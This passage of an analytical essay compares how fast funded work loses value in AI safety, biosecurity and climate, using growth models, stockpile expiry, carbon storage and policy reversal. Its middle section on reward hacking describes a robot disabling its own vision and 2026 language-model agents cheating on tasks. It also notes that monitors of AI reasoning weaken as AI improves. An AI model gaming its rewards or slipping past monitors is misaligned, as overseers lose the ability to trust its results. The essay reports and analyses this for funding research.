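Some MATS participants have gone on to help lead or found AI safety organisations. Ryan Kidd took part in the MATS pilot, sent an organiser a document on how to improve it, and has helped lead the programme since late 2022. Marius Hobbhahn attended in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, one of the evaluators to which OpenAI now gives access. One alumnus told MATS that Apollo would not exist without the programme.

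BlueDot's record allows a rough estimate of how many people each new person adds to the field on average. 80,000 Hours supposes that BlueDot's courses made each of the nearly 1,000 people with safety jobs about 10% more likely to join the field, equivalent to nearly 100 careers. BlueDot started in 2021 and has seven staff. If it had always had seven, each would have added roughly three careers a year. That is about ten times the required rate, but most trainees don't become trainers. If a tenth of them did, and were as effective as BlueDot's staff, each new person would add an average of 0.3 others a year, which is almost exactly enough. The effect of the courses and the share of trainees who become trainers are both guesses, so the estimate shows only that net growth of 10% is possible.

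A tenth looks optimistic given the kind of people now entering the field. Two fieldbuilding organisations, Kairos and Constellation, estimate that programmes will train about 2,000 research fellows in 2026 and only about 300 fellows for other roles. Most participants in Kairos's fellowship for university group organisers have also gone on to do research. The balance may shift somewhat with new funding, as Kairos (2026) has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving to find and support talent over two years.

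### Why growth slows down

Two thousand new research fellows in a year is a lot for a field that had just over a thousand full-time workers in 2025, and many of the fellows will struggle to find jobs or mentors. 80,000 Hours describes a shortage of experienced managers and openings that attract hundreds of applicants, few of whom have what employers want. In the 2024 survey, alumni got least from mentors who had little time for them or little experience. *Behind the Paper Explosion* also suggests that experienced mentors help, since first-time computer science authors do better on all three of its retention measures if they have an established co-author, though established researchers may also choose the most promising newcomers. If good mentoring depends on senior people, the field can't grow much faster than it produces them.

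Suppose net growth starts at 40% a year and halves every two years. After five years, the growing assets are worth 2.6 times their initial value, compared with 7.4 times under constant growth, and the required share is 38% instead of 13%. Cook and Corlouer also assume slowing growth in their second model, but the growing stock there includes money, so its growth rates don't measure talent alone.

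A more serious problem arises even if growth never slows. Under logarithmic returns, a group of researchers is worth roughly its share of the field, so it gains value only if it grows faster than the field. If the group a funder trained and the field both grow by 50% a year, the value of having trained that group stays the same. The effective g for most training programmes could therefore be close to zero under logarithmic returns, and then even a small amount spent on short-lived fixes would reduce the value of the whole.

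Assuming logarithmic returns may be too pessimistic for a field that is still far too small for its problem. If success requires some minimum number of competent people, those who help the field reach that number contribute more than a proportional share of the value.

Skills can go out of date too. Interpretability researchers' skills have transferred well to other problems so far, as an earlier section described, but only from one kind of human research to another. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, who expects AI to surpass top human experts in 2028, guesses that half of those who start in the next year will never catch up with AI systems as researchers. The post's reply is that many people, including some students, do useful work within a year of first getting involved. Both could be right, since someone who starts in January 2027 and contributes from the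 autumn has about a year of useful research before the end of 2028, and little time to train anyone else. The argument applies less to policy and communications, as the commenter accepts.

### A concept that has lasted ten years

Concepts remain available when researchers leave the field, which makes them attractive as lasting assets. One of the most successful is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats its purpose. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed it among five research problems. One example was a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision.

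Nobody had a language-model agent to study in 2016, yet the concept fits the cheating that AISI and Chen and colleagues found in the agents of 2026. It also fits the cheating that Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their training to prevent. The concept has outlasted remedies for particular cheats and has become more useful as developers have relied more on reinforcement learning.

It is also an unusually favourable case. Safe exploration, another of the five problems, has played a much smaller role in recent work on language models. Superposition guided interpretability research for several years, and Cammarata now argues that it was largely a mistake. If two of the five 2016 problems were no longer useful after ten years, the depreciation rate would be 0.05 a year, in the middle of the 0.02 to 0.1 range suggested earlier for general concepts.

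Other people would probably have noticed reward hacking by now, since it appears in almost every large training run. At the replacement rates suggested earlier for concepts, 0.1 to 0.5 a year, a funder could still count 37% of the original benefit after ten years at the lowest rate and less than 1% at the highest, before accounting for any depreciation.

A concept can therefore offset expiring fixes only if it makes enough later work easier. Cook and Corlouer give reasons for and against this. Existing research can break a problem into parts that more people can work on at once, and it can attract talented people. But newcomers then have more to learn, and progress may come to depend on a few hard questions. Cook's best guess is that these effects cancel out.

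### Counting people and their work only once

An estimate that adds the value of trained people to the value of the fixes they make can count the same benefit twice. If a researcher reduces risk only by producing fixes, the value of those fixes already includes the value of the researcher.

Suppose a researcher completes one unit of fixes each year, and the fixes have a half-life of one year. The useful stock is 1.40 units after five years and 1.44 after twenty, which is its maximum. A long career therefore does not make up for short-lived results, although it does keep someone available to make new fixes when the critical period comes. If the researcher also trains others and the group grows by 10% a year, the five-year stock is 2.04 units, 46% more than without growth. This increase is smaller than the group's own growth of 65% because some of the fixes date from when the group was smaller.

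Researchers also need salaries every year after they are trained, so a fair estimate credits training only with the difference it makes to what later money can buy. That difference could be large if money becomes plentiful and good people remain scarce. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* expects this, because donors from Anthropic will soon have much more to give.

Double counting is less of a danger for people whose value doesn't come from fixes. Another commenter argues that people in AI safety have most of their impact by helping others understand the risks and what to do about them, and very little through their research. But explaining and persuading are forms of influence, which also depreciates. At Cook's guess of 0.25 a year, influence lasts longer than a one-year fix but still loses more than 70% of its value in five years.

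### People learn by building things that expire

Funders often can't buy fixes and talent separately, although dividing spending into the two assumes they can. Most people learn to do safety research by running experiments on current models with someone who has done it before, rather than from a course alone. In the 2024 extension, 75% of MATS fellows published some result, as a paper, a post or code. Much of that work probably concerned models that developers have since replaced, but the fellows kept what they had learned. Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in the Coefficient Giving post, considers direct work and capacity building complementary, and thinks people doing direct work should spend more of their time on capacity building.

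Policy work can also produce both rules and lasting understanding. 80,000 Hours gives the example of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that started a wide public debate and was probably many policymakers' first encounter with the subject. The governor vetoed it in 2024, so it had no value as regulation, but some of the understanding it created remained.

This is the strongest reply to the objection that quick fixes are a waste of money. In the formula, a now stands for the share of a single project's value that consists of learning, rather than the share of a budget that a funder assigns to talent. If a is 0.2 and learning grows at 10% a year, a project whose fixes have a one-year half-life keeps 44% of its value after two years and 35% after five. A project consisting only of such fixes would keep 25% and 3%. Learning falls well short of a full offset, but it increases the share of value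 left after five years more than tenfold.

Funders can still influence how much learning a project produces. An experienced engineer working alone might build a monitoring tool faster than a team that includes two newcomers. Funding the team could still be the better choice if the critical period is five years away, but if it is one year away, funding the engineer is probably better. A programme's name is a poor guide to how much talent it builds, because a research grant to a professor who trains dozens of students may build more than a course whose graduates never find a mentor.

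The reply also depends on people doing the work. When AI agents find a fix in a few hours for under a thousand dollars, as they did in the experiments of Chen and colleagues, the only people who learn how to find the next one may be the researchers who built the benchmarks and checked the results. As agents take over this work, *a* falls, and fixes become cheap and teach people very little. Funders who want people to gain these skills will increasingly have to pay for that directly, for example by having new researchers check what the agents produce.

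## Decay in biosecurity and climate work

Biosecurity and climate projects lose value too, so applying a decay factor only to AI safety would make the other two fields look better than they are. Biosecurity is work to prevent and limit outbreaks of disease, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. Some biosecurity supplies have printed expiry dates, and governments have tested whether those dates are accurate.

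### Medicines and masks with an expiry date

Manufacturers generally give medicines a shelf life of one to five years, according to *Threats posed by stockpiles of expired pharmaceuticals in low- and middle-income countries*, and many drugs that governments hold for emergencies expire before any emergency comes. The yearly cost of renewing such a reserve is its purchase price divided by its shelf life. A hypothetical $100 million reserve that lasts three years would cost about $33 million a year to renew.

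Drugs often remain usable past their labelled expiration dates. The US government set up the Shelf-Life Extension Program in 1986 to avoid replacing entire stockpiles every few years, according to *Expiration Dating Extension* by the FDA, the US drug regulator. The FDA periodically tests selected products and extends the dates of those that pass. *Stability Profiles of Drug Products Extended beyond Labeled Expiration Dates* (Lyon, Taylor and colleagues, 2006) analysed the results for 122 products in 3,005 manufacturing lots. Testing added at least a year to 88% of the lots. The average extension was 66 months, but extensions varied widely. With the average extension, a drug labelled for three years would last eight and a half, which would cut the cost of renewing the hypothetical reserve to about $12 million a year, plus testing.

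The programme picks products that are likely to be stable and requires proper storage, so its results don't apply to every medicine. But some active ingredients last for decades. *Expired Medication* describes tests on eight medicines 28 to 40 years out of date, in which 12 of 14 active compounds were still at least 90% intact. A compound that breaks down at a constant rate and loses no more than 10% in 28 years loses less than 0.4% a year.

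Protective equipment expires as well. Respirator masks often have a shelf life of about five years. In 2019 Canada threw away about two million N95 masks that had passed theirs, and within a year hospitals were short of masks. Many of the discarded ones might still have worked. When US government researchers tested thousands of stockpiled respirators, many of them past their dates, about 98% still filtered air to the required standard. (Old straps can also fail, and then a mask no longer seals against the face.)

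Governments can avoid much of the waste by rotating stock into ordinary use. *United States medical preparedness for nuclear and radiological emergencies* contrasts this with "buy and hold", in which the national stockpile stores a product and discards it when it expires. For drugs with a commercial market, a supplier can instead manage the reserve and sell older stock before it expires. Rotation works poorly for radiation treatments because hardly anyone outside government buys them.

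A reserve is expensive even when there is a commercial market for its contents. *The cost-effectiveness of inventory reserves for preventing drug shortages in Germany* estimates that a six-month reserve of medicines would cost about €163 million a year. Expiry accounts for €32 million of this, about a fifth, and the capital tied up in the stock accounts for €107.5 million. Of the variables in the study, how consistently warehouses use the oldest stock first has the most effect on how large a reserve is worthwhile.

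Renewal matters because the wait for a pandemic may be long. If a severe one has, for illustration, a 2% chance of starting each year, the mean wait is 50 years. A drug that lasts three years then has a 6% chance of being unexpired when the pandemic starts, and one that lasts eight and a half years has a 16% chance. Treating a single purchase as permanent protection would therefore overstate its value by a factor of 6 to 17. However, the owner of a stockpile knows when it will expire and can budget for a replacement, which is rarely possible for an AI safety fix.

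### Funding and surveillance after an outbreak

Preparedness budgets tend to shrink once people stop worrying. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the US government gave states and cities about $940 million in 2002 to prepare for health emergencies. By 2019 the same grants came to $675 million, or about half as much after inflation. Their real value therefore fell at a rate of 0.04 a year, which gives a half-life of 17 years. Readiness may have fallen faster than funding if health departments lost specialists they couldn't replace.

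Disease surveillance can stop more abruptly. The US aid agency's PREDICT project spent ten years looking for dangerous viruses in animals, and its funding ran out in September 2019, about three months before doctors identified the first covid-19 cases. Britain's random-sample survey of covid infections began in April 2020 and stopped in March 2023. Researchers kept the data and methods from both projects, but they can't detect a new outbreak without collecting new samples.

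Some of these cuts are reasonable. A frequent national survey of covid became less useful once most people had some immunity, so ending it wasn't necessarily neglect. But closing the whole system, instead of keeping a smaller one that could expand quickly, makes it harder to respond to future pandemics. If surveillance set up after one outbreak has a half-life of three years (a guess) and the yearly chance of a severe pandemic is again 2%, the formula for an uncertain date gives only an 8% chance that the surveillance will still be running when the next severe pandemic starts.

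### Assets that work against many diseases

Ventilation equipment lasts longer. Engineers commonly assume a life of about 15 years for a rooftop air-handling unit and 30 years for ducts, although filters need replacing every few months. A new virus doesn't make the equipment obsolete, because clean air reduces the spread of any airborne germ. Equipment with a life of 25 years has a 39% chance of still working when the pandemic in the example starts. Until then, it prevents ordinary infections, which gives the building's owner a reason to maintain it.

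A vaccine platform is a method of making vaccines against different diseases by changing only part of the recipe. Moderna could give its first volunteer an mRNA vaccine against covid-19 in March 2020, about nine weeks after scientists published the virus's genome, because years of earlier work on the platform carried over. The vaccines go out of date much sooner than the platform, and manufacturers have had to update them repeatedly as the virus changed. A correction trained into one AI model differs in a similar way from the recipe for making that correction.

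But a platform also needs factories, trained staff and political support. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Teams and production lines may not survive a decision like that, even though published knowledge does, so a platform's half-life depends partly on how often government policy changes.

### When AI weakened DNA-order screening

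Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for anything dangerous. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported that AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that this software often missed. The team then helped develop an update. According to *The Paraphrase Project*, a page by co-author Eric Horvitz, updated software can flag such proteins even after AI has altered their sequences.

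The trade publication GlobalSpec reports that the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial. The sequences were computer predictions, so it is unclear how the resulting proteins would behave in reality. The study is therefore more direct evidence of a weakness in the software than of danger to the public.

The screening software had not changed, but progress in AI made it less effective, as with monitors that read an AI model's written reasoning. A commenter quoted by the Science Media Centre called for continued attention and pointed to a harder problem ahead, predicting which newly designed proteins would be dangerous. A single episode can't establish a decay rate, but it shows that a funder should treat screening as a service that needs regular updates, which will have to come more often if AI tools improve faster.

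### Half-lives in biosecurity

The half-life below is the time an asset takes to lose half its value. For an asset with a fixed life, it is instead the time until half of a new batch reaches the end of that life.

| Asset | Half-life | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine discarded at its labelled date | 1 to 5 years | Manufacturers' labels |
| Medicine in the extension programme | About 6 to 11 years | Labels plus the measured average extension |
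| Respirator masks | About 5 years on the label, often longer in use | Labels and filtration tests |
| US grants for emergency preparedness | About 17 years | Measured spending, after inflation |
| Surveillance set up during an outbreak | 2 to 5 years | Judgement from a few cases |
| DNA-order screening without updates | 1 to 3 years | Judgement from one episode |
| Ventilation equipment and ducts | 15 to 30 years | Engineering service lives |
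| Vaccine platform | 10 to 20 years | Judgement |

Most of the measured figures are for physical goods and budgets. The evidence on surveillance, screening and platforms is no better than the evidence on AI safety.

### Why an avoided tonne of carbon dioxide lasts

Avoided carbon dioxide emissions are one product of climate work that hardly depreciates, because the warming they would have caused is long-lasting. In an article on Skeptical Science, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather explains that reaching zero emissions would stop the warming but not reverse it. After emissions stop, the ocean continues to absorb carbon dioxide, which has a cooling effect, but it also takes up less heat as it warms, and the two effects roughly cancel.

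Long-term warming is roughly proportional to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's (IPCC) best estimate is 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. Avoiding a billion tonnes therefore lowers the eventual temperature by about 0.00045°C, and most of that benefit lasts for centuries. But methane stays in the air for only about 12 years on average, so avoiding a tonne of it mainly reduces warming over the next few decades.

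Replacement matters less in climate work than in AI safety, because doing something sooner has a lasting benefit. Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that advises entrepreneurs on giving, estimates in its *Methodological Appendix* (2025) that speeding up the worldwide adoption of electric vehicles by one year would avert about 1.08 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases by 2050. Other people would have built the cars anyway, but having them sooner would still prevent those emissions.

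Avoided emissions must stay avoided for the benefit to last. Closing a coal plant five years early has a lasting benefit if the coal it would have burned stays in the ground, but it only delays the warming if another plant burns that coal ten years later.

### Storage that leaks

Removing carbon dioxide from the air creates a similar problem. A forest takes up carbon as it grows and releases it if it burns. The eventual temperature is then about the same as if the forest had never stored the carbon, although the world was slightly cooler in between. In *Considering durability in carbon dioxide removal strategies for climate change mitigation*, Streck, Minoli and colleagues define durability by both the length of storage and the risk of reversal. They note that contracts and policies usually cover much shorter periods than climate science does.

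Brunner, Hausfather and Knutti (2024), in *Durability of carbon dioxide removal is critical for Paris climate goals*, simulated the effects of temporary carbon storage over several centuries. In one scenario, the world keeps emitting 6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and stores the same amount for a typical period of 100 years, which produces 1.1°C more warming by 2500 than permanent storage would. They conclude that storage lasting less than 1,000 years is not enough to neutralise fossil emissions.

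The stock-and-flow formula from earlier gives nearly the same answer. With additions of 6 billion tonnes a year and an average storage time of 100 years, the stock levels off at 600 billion tonnes. Over 450 years the world removes 2,700 billion tonnes, of which about 2,100 billion escape. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, the escaped tonnes cause about 0.95°C of warming.

Whether temporary storage has any value depends on what the accountant is trying to measure. Suppose the stored carbon has a constant chance φ of escaping each year, and the discount rate exceeds the yearly growth in the damage from a tonne by ρ. Storing a tonne then has a share

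1 − φ/(φ + ρ) = ρ/(ρ + φ)

of the value of avoiding it permanently. With φ at 0.01, or 100 years of storage on average, and ρ also at 0.01, the share is one half. With 1,000 years of storage it is 91%. But someone who wants to keep the world below a temperature limit indefinitely gives no credit for delay, so ρ is zero, and any storage that eventually leaks is worth nothing. Both approaches are consistent, and much of the disagreement over forest credits comes from using one to answer the other's question.

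Carbon markets often keep a buffer, a reserve of credits that nobody may sell, to cover stored carbon that escapes. California's programme requires forest owners to keep carbon stored for 100 years and puts some of their credits into such a reserve. Badgley and colleagues estimated in 2022 that wildfires in the programme's first ten years had used up at least 95% of the credits set aside for a century of fires. The administrators had assumed a rate of loss, as AI safety analysts do, but observers could check the administrators' rate within a decade.

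### How learning curves compound

The best example of a compounding asset in climate work is the experience that makes clean technology cheaper. Solar modules cost about $106 a watt in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019, adjusted for inflation. Their price has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total capacity ever produced, a pattern called a learning curve. Lithium-ion battery prices have fallen by a similar percentage per doubling.

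The price C is proportional to X^(−b), where X is cumulative production. A 20% fall in price per doubling of X gives b = −log₂(0.8) ≈ 0.32. Buying an extra 1% of cumulative production therefore lowers the price by about 0.32% for every later buyer.

The price cut from one extra purchase shrinks over time, because the purchase becomes a smaller part of a growing total. But the number of buyers also grows. Suppose cumulative production rises by 25% a year, roughly solar power's pace over the past decade, and a subsidy pays for an extra amount ΔX. The proportional price cut is bΔX/X, and people buy 0.25X of new capacity each year, so their total yearly saving is

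0.25X × C × bΔX/X = 0.08 × C × ΔX

X cancels, and the saving shrinks only because the price keeps falling, at 0.32 × 0.25, or 0.08 a year. The saving therefore has a half-life of about nine years. The savings over all future years, without discounting, add up to C × ΔX, the cost of the extra panels. The subsidy pays for itself through lower prices for later buyers, and the panels also produce clean electricity.

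The industry's experience therefore compounds, but the benefit of a single contribution slowly fades. The calculation leaves out the extra demand that lower prices create, which would increase the benefit. It also assumes that production causes the whole fall in price, so the benefit is smaller if research and progress in other industries would have caused part of the fall anyway.

Because the savings are worldwide, a country's policy can matter more than its own emissions suggest. Founders Pledge's *All In* notes that the US will directly produce at most 10% of global emissions this century, and recommends judging policies by their long-term global effects, including faster progress in clean technology. Learning is therefore an attractive target for funders, but solar panels and batteries are now so widespread that one more grant has little effect. A grant can do more for a newer technology,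 for which the next doubling is cheap, provided that costs fall as they did for solar.

### The reversal of US climate policy

Climate policy is the part of climate work most like AI governance. The US passed a large infrastructure law in 2021. In 2022 it passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which subsidised clean energy through tax credits. The Environmental Protection Agency also limited emissions from vehicles and power plants. President Trump began to undo these policies on his first day back in office in January 2025. That July, Congress passed a budget law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which ended the tax credits for electric vehicles within three months and closed those for wind and solar to most projects not under construction by July 2026.

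Jenkins, Farbes and Haley (2025) modelled the effects in *Impacts of the One Big Beautiful Bill On The US Energy Transition*. The table shows their projected cuts in US greenhouse gas emissions compared with 2005.

| Policies | Cut by 2030 | Cut by 2035 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biden-era policies continue | 25–27% | 40–44% |
| Executive repeals only | 22% | 32% |
| Executive repeals and the budget law | 20% | 25% |

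The budget law adds about 470 million tonnes to annual greenhouse gas emissions by 2035. Together, the law and executive action add 1.0 to 1.25 billion tonnes in 2035. Slightly more than half of that comes from executive action, which needed no vote in Congress. If the increase builds up evenly from zero in 2025, it totals 5 to 6 billion tonnes over the decade. That would raise the eventual temperature by about 0.0025°C if all the gases are treated as carbon dioxide.

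A separate model produced similar results. *Taking Stock 2025* (King, Kolus and colleagues, 2025) projected an emissions cut of 26–35% by 2035, compared with 38–56% in the previous year's edition. Policy does not account for all of that change, because the forecast also includes rapid growth in electricity demand from data centres. To isolate the effect of the regulations, the report also modelled a scenario in which the EPA rules and California's power to set its own vehicle standards stayed in place. Emissions in 2040 were 600 to 800 million tonnes lower in that scenario.

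The repeals continued in 2026. In February, the EPA finished repealing its greenhouse gas standards for new vehicles, and in May it delayed limits on some refrigerant gases by two to six years, according to Rhodium Group's *Taking Stock 2026*. The EPA also withdrew its 2009 endangerment finding, the legal basis for regulating greenhouse gases. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that repealing the car and power plant standards will cause about $780 billion in harm from air pollution, on top of the lost climate benefits. As of September, courts had not decided whether the agency could abandon climate regulation altogether, according to Law360's *EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation*.

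Emissions take time to respond when a climate policy is repealed. Rhodium Group estimates that US emissions rose by 2.4% in 2025. In its summary of Rhodium's findings, the Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group, attributes the rise to a cool winter, data centres and expensive natural gas, and says the rollbacks were too recent to have caused it. Ending a subsidy can temporarily increase its effect. Rhodium expects record solar and battery construction in 2026 and 2027, partly because developers are hurrying to claim credits before they expire.

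Cheap clean technology also limits the damage. Rhodium projects that emissions will be 27–41% below the 2005 level by 2040. That is almost the same range as a year earlier, when its forecast already assumed most of the repeals. The range is wide because emissions depend heavily on fuel prices and technology costs. In the least favourable scenario, emissions start rising again in 2036, so past progress in solar power and batteries doesn't guarantee further cuts.

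Ackva, Yang and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Robust to Risk* that the 2025 attack on US climate policy and funding removed only about half of it, and that what remained was still stronger than in early 2021. If the typical policy was three years old, losing half implies a decay rate of 0.23 a year, close to Cook's guess of 0.25 for influence over AI developers. As with the AI record, a single change of government caused nearly all the loss, so the match only weakly supports either number.

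### How a climate funder counts duration

Founders Pledge includes the chance of reversal in its estimates. It assumes that a regulation, or a law that needs only a simple majority, has a 50% chance of being reversed at the start of each four-year presidential term. For laws that need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, the chance is 10%. These assumptions, which imply half-lives of 4 and 26 years, are what Founders Pledge calls broad stylised facts rather than precise probabilities. They are far more pessimistic than the record of state referendums described earlier, but that record is weak evidence about contested federal energy policy.

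The method separates a policy, which can be reversed, from the effects it has already had. In one example, repealing the Inflation Reduction Act prevents about 16 gigawatts of wind power from being built each year, for a total of 173 gigawatts by 2035. The repeal has a 50% chance of being reversed in 2029 and again in 2033. Founders Pledge therefore counts about 16 gigawatts a year for the first four years, 8 for the next four and 4 for the last three, for a total of 106 gigawatts.

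Restoring the credits in 2029 would not create the turbines that went unbuilt in 2027. Multiplying the full 173 gigawatts by the 25% chance that the repeal lasts until 2035, which gives 43, would therefore understate the repeal's effect. AI governance can have lasting effects too. For example, a testing rule might lead a company to fix a dangerous fault before lawmakers repeal the rule. An estimate should then apply the decay to the rule's future effects and count the completed ones in full.

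Assuming a constant chance of reversal may be too pessimistic for old policies, since a policy that survives two changes of government has probably become established. Founders Pledge tested this for several policies by assuming that any policy still in force after two terms would last until 2050. The largest change was 13%, in the high estimate for electric vehicles. Later years affect the result less because much of the expected effect comes early.

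The 10% figure may be too optimistic for funding, because a law passed by a supermajority can be hard to repeal and still lose part of its budget. The 2021 infrastructure law passed the Senate with 69 votes, but the 2025 budget law cancelled some of its unspent climate funding.

Founders Pledge has also changed where and how quickly it gives. Its *Climate Fund Impact Report 2025* (2025) describes a $22.8 million investment in building up right-of-centre climate groups, intended to help policies survive changes of government. An earlier grant helped eight such groups defend a federal loan office for energy projects, and Congress kept the office in the 2025 law. The energy secretary also praised the office, so it is hard to say how much the grant contributed.

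The fund tries to spend donations within a year. One reason, according to Founders Pledge's *$178M Over Six Years* (2026), is that a grant's cost-effectiveness "depreciates quickly". This depreciation comes from opportunities, such as a vote in Congress, that disappear while a funder waits. It is therefore similar to the Center for AI Safety's discount on later research, and does not measure how long a grant's results last.

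### Half-lives in climate work

| Asset | Half-life | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoided tonne of carbon dioxide | Many centuries | Measurements and climate models |
| Avoided tonne of methane | About 8 years in the air | Measured atmospheric lifetime |
| Carbon stored deep underground | Thousands of years or more | Geological evidence and models |
| Carbon stored in a forest | About 20 to 200 years | Judgement, varying with fire, disease and logging |
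| Savings from an extra purchase of solar panels | About 9 years | Calculated from measured prices and a rounded growth rate |
| Regulation or simple-majority law | 4 years | Founders Pledge's assumption |
| Law needing 60 Senate votes | 26 years | Founders Pledge's assumption |
| US climate policies of 2021 to 2024 | About 3 years | Estimate from one reversal |

Strong evidence supports the physical half-lives in the table, but a climate grant rarely pays for emissions reductions directly. It usually pays for advocacy or research that may lead to a policy, which may then reduce emissions. The work can lose its value at any point before emissions fall, and only the reductions that happen are nearly permanent.

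## Comparing AI safety, biosecurity and climate per dollar

Comparing the three fields requires an estimate of how much good a dollar does in each, plus a decay factor if that estimate leaves decay out. Published estimates for reducing existential risk differ by a factor of several thousand, and few come with an estimate of how long the work will last.

### Published figures for existential risk

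Duffy's 2023 report for Rethink Priorities describes twelve scenarios for a $100 million project. Each scenario sets the chance that the project has any effect, the chance that the effect is good, the harm if it is bad, and the fall in risk if the project succeeds. Duffy calls three of the scenarios implausible. In the other nine, the expected reduction in risk ranges from about 0.2 to 7.2 basis points per billion dollars. A project needs to reduce risk by about 1.5 basis points per billion dollars to be ten times as cost-effective as buying malaria nets, even if only the next few generations count.

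These figures cover existential risk in general, not AI in particular.

NunoSempere estimates the value of technical AI safety research from the guess, described at the start, about what the whole community has achieved. The median cost is $27 million per basis point of risk removed, or 37 basis points per billion dollars, in a range from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion. The mean depends heavily on which ratio is averaged. Averaging the cost per basis point gives $94 billion, because cases in which the community has removed almost no risk dominate the total. Averaging the basis points bought per million dollars gives 0.136, equivalent to $7.4 million per basis point. A funder with a fixed budget should use the average of basis points per dollar, since that is the expected benefit of the grant.

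Some of the other figures NunoSempere collects are prices people would pay, not estimates of what a project achieves. A forum user called Linch would pay $100 million to $1 billion for a basis point, based on a gut feeling about the available grants. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, mentioned $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point. At that price, existential risk work would apparently still beat global health.

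Eli Lifland's range of $125 to $1,250 per life saved, which Duffy cites, is equivalent to Linch's range. With 8 billion people alive, a basis point of extinction risk equals 800,000 expected deaths, so Lifland's range converts to $100 million to $1 billion per basis point. Lifland used risk reductions that people commonly assumed at the time, so both ranges may come from the same guess rather than support each other independently.

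Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model, a tool for comparing charitable projects, is the clearest about how long effects last. It assumes that a project changes the risk for a few decades but not permanently. NunoSempere reports the model's default as a 0.6% reduction in existential risk for $8 billion to $20 billion, and converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. Those converted figures are too low by a factor of about 80. A reduction of 0.6 percentage points is 60 basis points, so each basis point costs $133 million to $333 million. If the 0.6% is instead a proportional cut in the existing risk, which is how the model measures effectiveness, each basis point costs even more.

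| Source | Basis points per $1 billion | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greaves and MacAskill, AI safety | At least 0.1 | Hidden in the share of catastrophes averted |
| Duffy, without the implausible scenarios | 0.2 to 7.2 | Hidden in total risk over 120 to 180 years |
| Rethink Priorities, cross-cause default | At most 3 to 7.5 | Explicit, a few decades |
| NunoSempere, technical AI safety | 0.8 to 560, median 37 | Hidden in the guess about risk removed |

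None of these figures gives a ratio between AI safety and biosecurity or climate work. The initial ratios used below are therefore assumptions.

### A spending model without decay

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks what share of its income a country should devote to the problem. In the model, people give up some consumption for T years, and then a single risk of extinction arrives. The best share, s, satisfies

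s ÷ (1 − s) = η × p × V

where η is the percentage fall in risk from 1% more spending, p is the risk that remains, and V is the value of a person's remaining life relative to consumption. In the baseline, the risk without any spending is 1%, at most half of it is removable, and one full year of GDP would remove half of that half. With T at ten years, the recommended spending is 15.8% of GDP every year.

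This model assumes that safety work keeps its value, so a dollar spent in the first year helps as much as one spent in the tenth. If the danger is 20 years away instead of ten, the recommended share falls to 10.2%, because more years of investment make up for investing less each year. The extra years would make up for far less if most of the early work was no longer useful.

The March 2025 version also seems to overstate the benefits tenfold by measuring the value of life in years of consumption but spending in ten-year periods. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, and in the model it lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones values a life ten years from now at roughly 120 times yearly consumption, and the model treats yearly consumption as equal to GDP. The 0.33 percentage point reduction in risk is therefore worth about 0.4 years of GDP, a quarter of the cost.

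With both expressed in years, the first dollar spent at the baseline values returns about 42 cents, and the best amount to spend is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, the lower of the two median answers in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the best amount to spend in the corrected model is about 8% of GDP a year. Heavy spending can therefore still be justified, but only at a higher risk than the 1% that Jones considers sufficient in an interview with Stanford GSB (2026).

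Depreciation further raises the risk needed to justify spending. If a country spends the same amount each year for ten years and the work depreciates at 0.25 a year, 37% of it remains at the end. The first dollar then breaks even only at a risk of about 6.4%, so at a 5% risk the best level of steady spending falls from 8% of GDP to zero. A government that knew when the risk would arrive could avoid part of this loss by spending later.

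### When not to apply a decay factor

An estimate of how much each dollar reduces the final risk should not be discounted again for depreciation. Duffy's sixth scenario, for example, is worth 3.2 basis points per billion dollars. Multiplying that by 0.46, the factor for a three-year half-life and a mean wait of five years, gives just under 1.5, which is below the level needed to be ten times as good as malaria nets. If the 3.2 figure already includes depreciation, this multiplication counts it twice and makes a good project look marginal.

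To check whether an estimate already accounts for depreciation, an analyst can ask the estimator what the figure would be if the work were certain to stop functioning after a year. A much lower answer means the original figure already contains some assumption about duration. An analyst who disagrees with that assumption should replace it. For example, if the estimator assumed that 70% of the value would survive and the analyst expects 46%, the analyst should multiply the figure by 0.46 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.66.

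If the answer is "the same", the full decay factor applies. The analyst can change how long the effect lasts in the cross-cause model.

### Three half-lives for each field

The comparison below starts from estimates that don't include depreciation and applies the formula for an uncertain date, λ/(λ + δ), which gives the share of value left. For AI safety and biosecurity, the date is when the catastrophe would happen. For climate, it is when emissions would fall, because the reductions are nearly permanent after that.

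The half-lives are judgements based on the ranges in earlier sections. For AI safety, the low value represents a method for addressing a specific fault, the middle value a mixed portfolio, and the high value general concepts. For biosecurity, the low value represents screening software or emergency surveillance, the middle value medicines with extended expiry dates, and the high value ventilation or vaccine platforms. For climate, the low value is Founders Pledge's assumption for ordinary laws, the high value is its assumption for laws that need 60 Senate votes, and the middle value is between the two.

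| Field | Half-life: low, middle, high | Share left, mean wait 5 years | Share left, mean wait 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI safety | 1, 3, 10 years | 0.22, 0.46, 0.74 | 0.07, 0.18, 0.42 |
| Biosecurity | 2, 8, 20 years | 0.37, 0.70, 0.85 | 0.13, 0.37, 0.59 |
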